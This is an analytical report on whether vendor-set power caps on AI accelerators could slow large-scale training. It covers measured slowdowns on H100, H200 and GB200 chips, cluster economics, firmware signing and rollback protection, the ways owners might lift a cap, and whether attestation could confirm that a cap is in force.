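Switching power is proportional to *V*² × *f*, the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. In the upper part of a chip's range, the voltage rises roughly in proportion to the frequency, so

switching power ∝ *f*² × *f* = *f*³

Halving a chip's switching power therefore reduces its clock speed to 79 per cent of its original value (the cube root of one half).

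An idealised 700-watt accelerator uses 100 watts for leakage and memory at any clock speed, and the other 600 for switching at full speed. Its switching power is proportional to the cube of its frequency. A 400-watt cap leaves 300 watts for switching, half the original amount, so the chip keeps about 79 per cent of its frequency. The cap therefore cuts power by 43 per cent but speed by only about 21 per cent.

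The cube rule stops working at the voltage floor, the lowest voltage the chip will use. From there, only *f* can fall, so power falls linearly with it. Chips reach this point fairly early. *Going green* (2022), a study of how to tune GPUs for energy efficiency, found that the voltage of an A100, the H100's predecessor, stays flat up to 72 per cent of the peak clock frequency. On the RTX A4000, a workstation card, it stays flat up to 70 per cent.

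If the idealised chip's voltage stops falling at 70 per cent of full frequency, the chip draws 100 + 600 × 0.7³, or about 306 watts, at that point. Slowing the chip from full frequency to 90 per cent saves 163 watts, but below the voltage floor a further cut of 10 percentage points saves only 29. A 200-watt cap therefore slows the chip to 34 per cent of full frequency, rather than the 55 per cent that the cube rule alone would predict.

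Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, fitted a similar shape to measurements on four Nvidia models, from the A40 to the H200, running molecular simulations and a stress test. Power rises in a straight line up to a transition frequency *f*ₜ. Above it,

power = *W*₀ + *a*₁*f* + *a*₂(*f* − *f*ₜ)²

where *W*₀ is the power the chip draws at any speed and *a*₂ measures how steeply the extra cost grows. The fitted curves came within 2 per cent of the measured power, but the transition frequency varied from program to program, so no single formula converts watts to clock speed.

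If speed is proportional to frequency, a chip that follows this curve does the most work per joule at *f* = √(*f*ₜ² + *W*₀/*a*₂). This frequency rises with the fixed power *W*₀, because a faster chip spreads that power over more work. In a cluster, the servers and network switches add to the fixed power, so the most efficient cap is higher for a whole site than for a chip on its own.

### Measurements on real workloads

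Much of the public evidence comes from a computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany. For *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) capped 16 H100s and 16 H200s there at six levels from 200 to 700 watts. They ran each of two small benchmarks 50 times per chip at every level. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but twice the memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory.

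One benchmark, which multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers, was compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic speed limited its performance. Raising the cap from 200 to 400 watts made it much faster, but between 500 and 700 watts each extra 100 watts added only about 10 per cent. Two such steps raise speed by a factor of about 1.21, so a chip capped at 500 watts keeps about 83 per cent of its full speed. The idealised chip would keep 87 per cent.

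AI training uses lower-precision numbers and more varied operations. Mayr and colleagues, also at Erlangen, measured the training speed of Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, in *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), using four GPUs per server. When power was reduced from 700 to 400 watts per GPU, each H100 went from processing 30,271 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second to 24,853, and each H200 went from 34,107 to 22,286. They also trained a vision transformer, an image model with an architecture similar to a language model's.

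| Share of 700-watt speed kept | Cap of 400 W | Cap of 200 W |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised chip, cube rule only | 79% | 55% |
| Idealised chip with voltage floor | 79% | 34% |
| H100, language-model training (Mayr and colleagues) | 82% | 32% |
| H200, language-model training (Mayr and colleagues) | 65% | 26% |
| H100, vision-transformer training (Mayr and colleagues) | 85% | 38% |
| H200, vision-transformer training (Mayr and colleagues) | 72% | 24% |

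The idealised chip with a voltage floor comes close to the H100 at both caps. The match is partly luck, since the idealised chip's floor comes from a different chip and its 100 watts of fixed power is a round number. When the H100 was training a language model, removing the first 300 watts reduced its speed by 18 per cent, and removing the next 200 reduced it by another 50 percentage points.

The H200 loses more because its memory takes a larger share of the power. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the memory clock stayed the same at every cap, so the cuts had to come from the arithmetic units' power. In the matrix test, the H100's memory power levelled off at 100 to 110 watts, while the H200's kept rising with the cap. At 400 watts, the newer and more expensive H200 trained the language model more slowly than the H100.

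Each of these training tests ran within a single server, so they leave out the time that chips in a large cluster spend exchanging data with other servers. A power cap on the accelerators does not slow the network, so the percentage loss in training speed could be somewhat smaller in a real cluster.

Work limited mainly by memory speed is much less sensitive to a cap. The second benchmark of Ujeniya and colleagues mainly moved numbers in and out of memory. The H100 drew about 350 watts at its peak bandwidth and kept that bandwidth under a 200-watt cap. The H200 drew about 550 watts and lost bandwidth at caps of 300 watts and below. The vision transformer, which they ran on one GPU of each type, fell between the two benchmarks. The H100 ran it faster at low caps and the H200 at high ones, and their speeds were almost equal at 400 watts.

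Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, found that speed dropped suddenly on a newer chip when the cap was low enough. They ran a 27-billion-parameter language model on two RTX PRO 6000 server cards from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each of which can draw up to 600 watts. When the model solved mathematics problems one at a time, it produced about 48 tokens a second at caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts. The caps of 500 and 600 watts had no effect because each card drew only about 420 watts. At 300 watts, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1, and the whole server used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 watts.

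When the same cards served four requests a second, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token because it reduced power more than throughput. These tests covered inference, but they are relevant to training because reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, requires a model to generate large amounts of text.

Some training jobs would never reach a moderate cap. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports average power during training on Nvidia's B200 and B300. A large vision transformer drew 92 to 93 per cent of the chips' rated power. ResNet-50, an older image-recognition network, drew 58 per cent on the B200 and 46 per cent on the B300, apparently because the chips sat idle between its many small operations. A cap at 60 per cent of rated power would slow the vision transformer considerably but might barely affect ResNet-50. Large language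 models spend most of their training on large matrix multiplications, so they should behave more like the vision transformer.

Ujeniya and colleagues found that power could vary by up to 100 watts depending on whether the numbers being multiplied were random or constant, because random data make more transistors switch. A regulator would therefore have to measure a cap's effect on the kind of training it wanted to slow, rather than rely on a datasheet.

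### Caps that the chip does not keep

An accelerator can exceed a very low cap. In the memory test, an H200 capped at 200 watts drew about 250. Its control loop had already lowered the core clock to 345 megahertz, the slowest the chip supports, but the memory was using too much power for the total to stay within the cap. The same chip stayed within 200 watts in the matrix test, where the memory drew less.

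Mayr and colleagues had similar trouble with AMD's MI300X, which has a maximum power of 750 watts. It did not reliably enforce limits below 400 watts and drew more power than they had set. They consider AMD's software less mature than Nvidia's, so a later version might fix this.

The lowest power cap a chip accepts also varies. Afzal and colleagues list a minimum of 350 watts for their H100s and 400 watts for their H200s, although the other Erlangen tests capped both models at 200 watts. A vendor that wanted to cap chips far below their rated power might therefore need new firmware that also slowed the memory.

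### Making up the loss with more chips or more time

A cluster of slower chips trains more slowly. In large-scale training, all the accelerators usually have to finish one step before any can start the next, so the slowest one sets the pace. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect at a Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. When a power limit slows one server, the others also use less power because they are waiting for it. If Meta has to reduce a job's power, it is better off spreading the cut evenly across all the job's accelerators.

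A uniform cap would therefore slow the cluster by roughly as much as it slowed each chip. The slowdown might be slightly larger, because chips of the same model differ in how they use power. One of the H200s at Erlangen consistently used about 10 per cent more power for its memory than the others did. Under a cap, a chip like that would have less power left for arithmetic, and the rest of the cluster would have to wait for it.

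A power cap on each chip does not limit the number of chips or the length of the training run. If each chip runs at a fraction *s* of its uncapped speed, the owner can match the uncapped cluster's speed with 1/*s* times as many chips, or run the same number of chips for 1/*s* times as long.

In the compute-bound result, a 500-watt cap leaves 83 per cent of the throughput. A cluster of 10,000 chips at 700 watts draws 7 megawatts. About 12,100 chips capped at 500 watts do the same work and draw about 6 megawatts. The owner needs 21 per cent more chips but 14 per cent less power.

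This calculation omits the servers, the network and the cost of the chips. Each H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about a kilowatt, of which the equipment accounts for roughly 300 watts. If that amount stays fixed, the original cluster needs 10 megawatts and the larger one needs 9.7, so most of the saving disappears. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the 2,100 extra chips would cost about $66 million, not including servers or switches.

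The same method gives the following figures for the caps that Mayr and colleagues tested on language-model training:

| Cap per H100 | Chips that match 10,000 at 700 W | Power for the chips | Power with 300 W of other equipment per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W (no reduction) | 10,000 | 7.0 MW | 10.0 MW |
| 500 W, matrix test | 12,100 | 6.1 MW | 9.7 MW |
| 400 W, language-model training | 12,200 | 4.9 MW | 8.5 MW |
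| 200 W, language-model training | 31,200 | 6.2 MW | 15.6 MW |

The rows for 500 and 400 watts list almost the same number of chips because they come from different workloads, and on the H100 a cap slows the language model less than the matrix test. All the figures assume that the chips draw as much power as their caps allow and that a larger cluster is as efficient as a smaller one. In practice, more chips have to communicate more, so the owner would need somewhat more chips than the table shows.

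A developer could instead accept a longer run. With a 500-watt cap, the 29-day run on 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would take 35 days, or 1.21 times as long. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so that slowdown is equivalent to about seven weeks of growth. A 200-watt cap would make a run on H100s take 3.1 times as long, equivalent to about ten months of growth. A ten-month delay could matter a great deal to a developer racing competitors, whereas seven weeks is close to an ordinary schedule slip.

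### Sites that are short of electricity

In each case so far, the owner has lost either money or time. But if electricity is scarcer than chips, a lower power limit can increase the total computation. Ardestani and colleagues say that the supply of power now limits the largest data centres more than the supply of accelerators does.

They describe how Meta planned its 150-megawatt site around this constraint. The total throughput *T* at a per-chip limit of *p* watts is

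*T*(*p*) = *N*(*p*) × *f*(*p*), with *N*(*p*) = *P* / *g*(*p*)

Here *f*(*p*) is the speed of one accelerator at power limit *p*, *g*(*p*) is the power needed per accelerator, including its share of server and network power, and *P* is the power available to the site's computing equipment. *N*(*p*) is the number of accelerators that fit within *P*. Lowering *p* slows each accelerator but makes room for more of them, so the best limit is the one that maximizes *f*(*p*)/*g*(*p*).

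The GB200 accepts limits of up to 1,200 watts. Meta's engineers simulated large training jobs at lower settings and projected the following results, relative to that maximum:

| Limit per accelerator | Speed of each accelerator | Throughput of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

At 1,000 watts, each accelerator loses 5 per cent of its speed, but the site gains 9 per cent because it can hold more of them. The gain is smaller at 900 watts. Removing the first 200 watts slows each accelerator so little partly because the GB200's memory bandwidth does not change between 1,200 and 1,000 watts, though it falls by 15 per cent at 800.

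Meta chose 960 watts, 80 per cent of the maximum. Meta estimated that the site's power supply could support 86,000 accelerators at that limit, compared with 74,000 at 1,200 watts, and that total throughput would be about 11 per cent higher. It installed only about 83,000 because of other constraints, such as the number of connections its network switches could handle.

After installation, the engineers measured the racks' actual power and found that they could raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which added about 2 per cent to throughput. Software that adjusts the limits while jobs run added about 2 per cent more. If Nvidia had reduced the GB200's ceiling from 1,200 to 1,020 watts, Meta would have lost almost nothing except the freedom to use spare power at some moments.

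According to Afzal and colleagues, the Erlangen centre also caps the 700-watt H100s and H200s on its cluster at 500 watts by default.

Nvidia now markets this way of operating through its workload power profiles. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* reports energy savings of up to 15 per cent on the B200, with a performance loss of at most 3 per cent. A site with a fixed power supply could use the savings to run more GPUs and raise its throughput by up to 13 per cent.

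The largest gains were for scientific programs. For the four language models in the same comparison, power fell by 9 to 12 per cent and throughput rose by 6 to 8 per cent. In a separate set of four training jobs, the profiles cut the system's power by 8 to 12 per cent and the energy per job by 6 to 10 per cent. Since energy is power multiplied by time, those jobs took 1 or 2 per cent longer.

Nvidia's engineers also tried saving power on the B200 by lowering the clock speed alone. Cutting the site's power use by 5 per cent this way reduced performance by 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the training profiles. They explain that the 1,000-watt B200 already runs at an efficient clock speed, so lowering it further sacrifices a lot of performance. The profiles avoid much of this loss by taking power from parts of the chip that a job hardly uses. With the power limit unchanged, profiles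 that shift power towards the arithmetic units raised performance by 2 to 3 per cent in Nvidia's tests.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* advertises that a 500-megawatt site can run up to 30 per cent more GPUs at its most efficient settings. This is a marketing figure for the number of chips. Total computation would increase by less, since each chip runs more slowly.

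A moderate per-chip cap therefore does little to limit a developer that has a fixed supply of electricity and can buy more chips. It may even push the developer towards the power setting that gets the most training out of the site. The argument's second premise, that limiting each chip limits the cluster, fails in this case, even though the cap slows every chip.

### When a cap on each chip binds

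A cap does limit training if the owner cannot get more chips, for example because the vendor has sold out or a government restricts exports. The cluster then loses the full 17 per cent at 500 watts in the matrix test, or 18 per cent at 400 watts in language-model training on H100s, and the owner can recover it only by training for longer. Even then, the limit on the number of chips restricts training more than the cap does, since the cap reduces what those chips can do by only about a fifth.

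A power cap also limits training on an existing cluster for a while. Meta had to plan its site 6 to 12 months before the new accelerators were generally available, and its engineers say that moving accelerator racks afterwards would require re-laying much of the optical fibre. An owner who faced an unexpected cap could not add 20% more chips within a few weeks, even if the cap had freed enough electricity to run them. A vendor-set cap might therefore be more useful for slowing training for some months than for limiting it permanently.

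If an owner's electricity is limited, a very low cap reduces how much training it can do, even if it can buy as many chips as it wants. Mayr and colleagues found that language-model training was most energy-efficient at 400 watts on the H100 and 500 watts on the H200. Far enough below those levels, each chip's speed falls proportionally more than its power use, and adding chips no longer makes up for the loss.

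Suppose that a site has 10 megawatts of power and that each chip's supporting equipment uses 300 watts. Without a cap, the site can run 10,000 chips at 700 watts each. With a cap of 267 watts, the idealised chip runs at 57 per cent of full speed, but the site can run about 17,600 of them and do the same total work. A cap therefore reduces what the site can compute only if it is below roughly that level. At 200 watts, the site could run 20,000 chips, which would do the work of 6,400 uncapped ones at the speed Mayr and colleagues measured for language-model training on the H100. The vendor would have to cut each chip's power by more than 70 per cent to reduce the site's training by about a third, and the owner would have to buy twice as many chips to keep the loss that small.

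Caps that low would also hurt work that a regulator might not want to restrict, because the same accelerators that train models also run them for customers. Luo and colleagues measured the 3.1-fold drop at half of their cards' maximum power, and a cap can hurt other workloads more than it hurts large-scale training.

The right power cap would also change with each generation of chips. In Meta's planning figures, a GB200 limited to 960 watts does 2.4 times the work of an H100 at 700 watts. Even if a cap halved the GB200's speed, it would still do more work than the H100. A vendor would have to choose a new cap for every chip model, based on how fast the chip trains at each power level.

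## Whether the owner can lift the cap

The third premise of the argument for a cap is that the owner cannot lift it. The caps that slow training most also give the owner the most reason to attack them. An owner of 10,000 H100s capped at 500 watts would need about $66 million of extra chips to recover its speed, or $6,600 for each chip it already had. At 200 watts, the extra chips would cost about $660 million. In either case, lifting the cap would save the owner most of that money.

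### Durable against whom, and for how long

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS on building rules into AI chips, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round those rules, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. It distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, and the defences a chip needs depend on the context.

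A minimally adversarial owner dislikes the power cap and might use an easy way around it, but will not break the law or damage its relationship with its chip supplier. A large cloud company that buys every new generation of accelerators would probably fit this description.

A covertly adversarial owner will cheat if it expects to get away with it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a cryptography paper by Aumann and Lindell, analyses such cases, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, borrows its rule. Cheating does not pay if

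chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

With $66 million to gain and one chance in ten of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $660 million.

An openly adversarial owner does not mind being seen lifting the cap. It might be a government that has left a treaty, or a company that obtained its chips in breach of export controls and operates beyond the reach of the vendor's government.

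Ansari instead sorts adversaries by resources, into commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups and states. The two schemes overlap only partly. For example, a state that has signed a treaty may have excellent laboratories and still need to keep any cheating secret.

Whether a cap holds depends as much on how long it must last as on who owns the chip. Accelerators often stay in service for around five years. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that someone finds a usable flaw in the cap, the chance that it lasts five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, the chance is 33 per cent for five years but 89 per cent for six months. These rates are invented, but they show how much less secure a chip needs to be for a short pause than for a permanent limit.

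### Where a limit can sit

| Place | Who may change the limit | What the limit relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver setting | Anyone with root access | The administrator's choice |
| Server's management controller | Anyone with its administrator password | Control of that password |
| Vendor-signed firmware | The vendor, by signing a new version | A secret signing key and firmware without serious flaws |
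| Fuses set at manufacture | Nobody, once the chip has left the factory | A permanent physical change, and a chip that obeys it |
| The circuit itself | Nobody, short of making a different chip | The design of the hardware |

Nvidia's *Managing Power Capping*, a guide for servers with eight GPUs, lists three limits on a GPU's power. The VBIOS, the firmware that starts up the GPU, defines the maximum. An administrator can set a second limit through nvidia-smi, and a third can come through the management controller. A small controller on the GPU applies the lowest of the three.

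In the guide's example, a GPU accepts any power limit from 200 to 1,000 watts and starts at 700. When an administrator restricts the whole server to 6 kilowatts, the GPU's limit falls to 562 watts.

The owner controls two of the three limits. Nvidia's *Redfish API* describes how a data centre's power-management software sets limits for individual GPUs through the management controller, on systems from the DGX H100 to the GB300. In *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user named Enrico reported being unable to raise a GPU above 700 watts from the operating system because the management controller held a second limit. Enrico did not know who had set it, but after raising it, could run the GPU at up to its 900-watt maximum.

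In all three contexts, a power setting is therefore not a durable limit on a developer that owns its cluster, because changing it is a normal and authorised use of the machine. If a law-abiding owner leaves the setting alone, it does so because of the law, and the chip adds no further constraint.

### How a signature protects the maximum

The power ceiling is harder to change because it comes with firmware that only the vendor can sign. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and the chip uses the public key to check what the vendor has signed. In the RSA system, leaving out some padding, the vendor computes

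signature = *h*(firmware)ᵈ mod *n*

and the chip checks that

signatureᵉ mod *n* = *h*(firmware)

Here *h* is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. The numbers *n* and *e* are public, and *d* is the private key. If an owner edited the firmware to raise the maximum power from 700 to 900 watts, the hash would change and the old signature would no longer match. Making a new signature requires *d*, and the known way to derive *d* from the public numbers is to factor *n*, which has about 925 decimal digits in the signatures Nvidia uses.

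A signature helps only if something checks it every time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations of the H100 and B200, contain a separate security processor that starts as soon as the chip has power and runs from read-only memory. In a sequence called secure boot, it checks the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece checks the one after. The owner's driver delivers the firmware files, but the GPU itself checks them.

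On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the documented protection extends to power management. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes signed code that reserves a write-protected region of memory for data that power management needs. Only the most privileged signed code can then access that region. The code that reserves the region also verifies the firmware of the GPU's other controllers after each reset. One of these is abbreviated PMU, as is the controller that picks the lowest power limit.

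Nvidia lets software change some settings through the security processor without new firmware. The documentation calls these settings "knobs", and they include the memory's error-correction mode. The published examples do not include the maximum power. If Nvidia made it a knob, the strength of that limit would depend on the rules about who may change it.

This evidence gives good reason to think the ceiling would last. An owner with full administrative access can choose any setting up to the maximum, but raising the maximum requires Nvidia's signature. Nvidia has also kept improving its firmware protection. It dates firmware authentication on its data-centre GPUs to the V100, released in 2017. The next two generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware and defences against deliberately induced faults, and Hopper moved the start of the authentication chain onto the chip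 itself.

Large developers also have a commercial reason not to break the lock. They need driver updates, repairs and a place in the queue for the next generation of chips, all of which come from the company that set the limit.

### Lowering a ceiling after the sale

The case is weaker for chips that owners already have. Suppose Nvidia sold an accelerator with a 700-watt maximum and later issued firmware that lowered the maximum to 500 watts. The original firmware would still have a valid signature, so secure boot alone would not stop the owner from reinstalling it.

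Rollback protection closes this gap. The chip stores a minimum version number, and firmware runs only if

signature is valid, and version ≥ stored minimum

The stored minimum can go up but never down. Chips often keep it in fuses, tiny elements that a manufacturer can permanently alter with an electric current. Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes such a scheme for its automotive computers. In a companion page, Nvidia adds that it burns its own version fuses on the production line and that software cannot program them. New chips can therefore reject firmware that Nvidia has found to be flawed, but chips made earlier keep their lower minimum and would presumably still accept that firmware.

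Data-centre products may be stricter. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that, for customers who use Nvidia's security features on Hopper servers, rollback from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the chip blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia won't help customers install it.

In either case, rollback protection takes effect only once the owner installs the newer version, so an owner who prefers 700 watts can decline the update. CNAS would have a security module block any chip whose firmware is out of date, but current accelerators lack the complete mechanism. This makes the idea somewhat less appealing, because a vendor can cap its next chip at the factory but needs the owner's cooperation to cap a running cluster.

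### Fuses and missing circuits

A vendor could try to make a limit more permanent by taking it out of firmware. Fuses, which also store version numbers and keys, can switch off parts of a chip. Manufacturers do this to sell chips with small defects as cheaper models with fewer working units.

A fuse could permanently store a cap of 500 watts, but the firmware that runs the power-control loop would still have to read and enforce it. Switching off a fifth of a chip's arithmetic units lowers its peak rate by a fifth at any given clock speed, and no control loop is needed to maintain the reduction. A vendor that wanted a lasting reduction in computation might therefore do better to limit computation directly.

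Rohlf (2024), a sceptic about hardware controls on AI, writes that a limit built purely in hardware would be harder to defeat than one in firmware, but would cost more per chip and be harder to update. Updates matter for a power cap because it would need a new value for each generation of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a different control in hardware despite these drawbacks, because a firmware mechanism can have a single point of failure. It would spread thousands of small security blocks across the circuitry of future chips.

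### Years of possession

Nvidia designed the protections in the H100's confidential computing mode to keep a tenant's data safe from the company that runs the cloud, not to hold an owner to a performance limit. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines this mode. The design assumes an attacker who can reach the machine and may try to install altered firmware, and it uses secure boot to counter this. It does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package, an attack its designers consider highly impractical. It also does not try to guarantee that the GPU keeps running, since a cloud company can always switch it off.

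These assumptions are reasonable when the attacker wants a tenant's data. But an owner who wants more watts can study a chip in its own laboratory for years, with nobody watching, and can accept ruining some. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and its later report *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the point. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Ansari quotes, likewise found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

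Ansari's reply is that physical attacks scale badly. Even a state with specialised laboratories would find it uneconomic to alter thousands of chips one at a time. The argument is easiest to see as a sum:

cost of lifting the cap = *F* + *N* × *c*

where *F* is the cost of finding a way, *N* the number of chips and *c* the cost of applying it to each. For the 10,000 H100s capped at 500 watts, the total has to stay below $66 million, or $6,600 a chip, before lifting the cap beats buying more hardware. If the work destroyed one chip in ten, that alone would use up about $3,100 of the $6,600. With the 200-watt cap, however, the owner could spend up to $66,000 a chip, about twice what each one cost.

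Rohlf worries about the case where *c* is close to zero. If every chip runs the same flawed firmware, an attacker who finds the flaw once can use it on all of them. He wants the cost of defeating the limits to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, and thinks that anything less than a near-perfect implementation will have little long-term value. He also expects repairs to be slow, because the adversary owns the machines that need patching. He concedes that Apple's security processor for the iPhone has held up well, but its attackers had much less to gain than a state trying to escape export controls.

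A signature does not protect against such a flaw. Gu and colleagues point out that secure boot establishes that firmware is authentic, but authentic firmware can still have vulnerabilities. If the vendor signs the wrong file, authentic firmware can also do something the vendor never meant to allow.

### What happened to earlier limits

Nvidia made a mistake of roughly this kind in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up its graphics cards, so in February it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. About three weeks later, it published a driver for developers that disabled the limiter in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and miners could use them to run the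 cards at full speed. Nvidia then produced revised cards with a stronger limiter, but outside developers had restored full mining speed on many of them by the middle of 2022, about a year after they went on sale.

The limiter is an imperfect comparison for a power cap. It had to recognise one kind of program and leave games alone, and it depended partly on a driver that the owner installs. A maximum wattage is a simpler rule and is enforced deeper in the device. But the people who wanted the limiter removed were hobbyists and mining firms, with far smaller budgets than an AI developer, and the limiter first failed without anyone attacking it.

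According to Byrne, in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, Intel disables several features in certain models of its Xeon server chips code-named Sapphire Rapids. Its On Demand programme let customers pay to activate those features after purchase. Byrne compared this to BMW charging drivers for heated seats already installed in their cars. Intel appears to have wound down the programme by late 2025.

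Intel On Demand is a precedent for one part of the argument, because Intel left working circuitry switched off in chips it had sold and controlled the means to turn it on. It is weak evidence that a power cap would last. The disabled features were extras for jobs such as compression and encryption, and customers who wanted them could pay to enable them. Owners could not pay to lift a regulator's cap, and the cap would limit the chip's main function, so they would have more reason to try to defeat it.

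Chips that Nvidia slowed for export are closer to what a regulator would want. To comply with US rules on sales to China, Nvidia introduced the A800 in 2022, a version of its A100 with slower connections between chips. It said at the time that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the government's limit. The later H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has published little about how it imposed these reductions. Specifications for the H20 list far fewer active computing units than the H100 has, which suggests the factory switched some off permanently. An owner who restored the lost performance would have good reason to keep quiet, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that the reductions have held.

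Still, when Nvidia had to satisfy a government that a chip would stay slow even if its owner wanted it to run faster, it reduced the chip's interconnect and arithmetic performance. It did not sell a full-speed H100 with a lower power maximum.

### Which owners a ceiling would stop

A ceiling set at the factory would probably restrain a minimally adversarial owner for as long as its chips were in service, because lifting it would take deliberate, specialised work on equipment that the owner needs the vendor to support. Ansari takes a similar view of commercial companies in general, and thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can in principle counter most of what they would try. The ceiling is more likely to fail through the vendor, which might publish the wrong firmware or agree to a customer's request to raise it.

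The chance of detection matters more than how hard the cap is to remove when the owner is covertly adversarial. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves a lasting trace, and thinks this could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Ansari proposes the same standard and compares it to nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating rather than make it impossible. The risk of detection would deter an owner from physically tampering with thousands of chips. But exploiting a firmware flaw might leave no trace on the hardware, so inspectors would also need some way to check what each chip was running.

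No public evidence supports relying on a firmware cap for years against an openly adversarial owner with a state's resources. O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against such attackers as an open research problem. Finding a way around the cap might take such an owner some months, and that delay could be useful in a crisis. But Rohlf notes of hardware controls generally that an adversary takes the shortest path to the computation it needs. If comparable chips without a cap are available, it can use those instead of lifting the cap.

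## Whether outsiders can tell that the cap is in force

A covertly adversarial owner respects a power cap only if it expects someone to notice a breach, so the fourth premise is that outsiders could notice one. A regulator or a rival government would want to know whether every accelerator in a cluster is limited to, say, 500 watts. Attestation provides signed evidence about a chip's firmware, and meters provide evidence of how much electricity the chip uses.

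### How attestation works

Nvidia has published only overviews of how attestation works on its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on the H100 from patents, talks and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip. Together with Nvidia's and Intel's documentation, their account gives five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. Each chip has a different key, which only a security processor inside the chip can read.
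2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature.
3. The chip records measurements of its firmware. A measurement is typically a hash of a piece of firmware.
4. The outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number and the measurements into a report, and signs it with a key that derives from identities embedded in the silicon.
5. The outsider checks the signature, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the chip's certificates, and compares the measurements with reference values. Intel, whose own attestation service works with Nvidia's, calls these "golden measurements".

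The random number prevents the owner from submitting an old report. If *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are the measurements and *r*₁ to *r*ₖ the reference values, the outsider accepts the report only if

signature is valid, and random number matches, and *mᵢ* = *rᵢ* for every *i*

Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, because confidential computing on their eight-GPU server did not yet support more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system in which the protection covers several GPUs and the links between them. A training cluster has thousands of GPUs, but an inspector who only wanted to check firmware could in principle collect a separate report from each one.

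Nvidia makes the chips, issues their certificates, publishes the reference values and runs a service that does the comparison. A US regulator might accept this, but the Chinese government would have to trust an American company's assurance that American clusters were running slowly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) instead proposes that a separate processor do the checking, with an open-source design that both sides could audit.

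### Firmware versions and power settings

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what an outsider learns from an attestation. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU, including its model and unique identifier, the versions of its driver and VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU), and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. Many of the others concern certificates and signatures. None of the 31 entries is a power limit, setting or reading.

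One entry records whether the measurements match the reference values. Nvidia does not explain in its list what each measurement covers, so one of them could include power data. However, they probably do not include the power limit an administrator sets, which is normally set through the driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user found that attestation still succeeded with a modified driver. According to a reply, the signed measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself.

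Fixed reference values also work better for firmware than for settings. Two healthy H100s with the same firmware should produce the same measurements, but their owner may have set one to 450 watts and the other to 650. If the chip hashed its power setting, Nvidia would need a reference value for every permitted setting. Nvidia avoids this problem for its server platforms, where its *TPM Reference Measurements* includes only values that stay the same across system configurations.

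A legitimate change has already caused attestation to fail on healthy GPUs. To keep GPUs with faulty memory in service, Nvidia permanently disables the bad memory channels through fuses. This changes the measurements, and Nvidia warned that older drivers would not recognise the new values.

A future chip could avoid the matching problem by reporting its power limit as a number, which the outsider would compare with the cap. But the owner could change the limit right after a report, so the outsider would need either frequent reports or proof that the limit was locked.

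Attestation is better suited to checking the power ceiling. The VBIOS defines the maximum power, and the attestation result includes the VBIOS version. An outsider could look up the maximum if Nvidia published it for each version, but the attestation documentation has no such table. Nvidia would also have to confirm that nothing outside the measured firmware can change the maximum. For example, each board stores power management data in its inforom, which has its own version number. Nvidia's management tool displays that number, but the list of attestation results does not include it.

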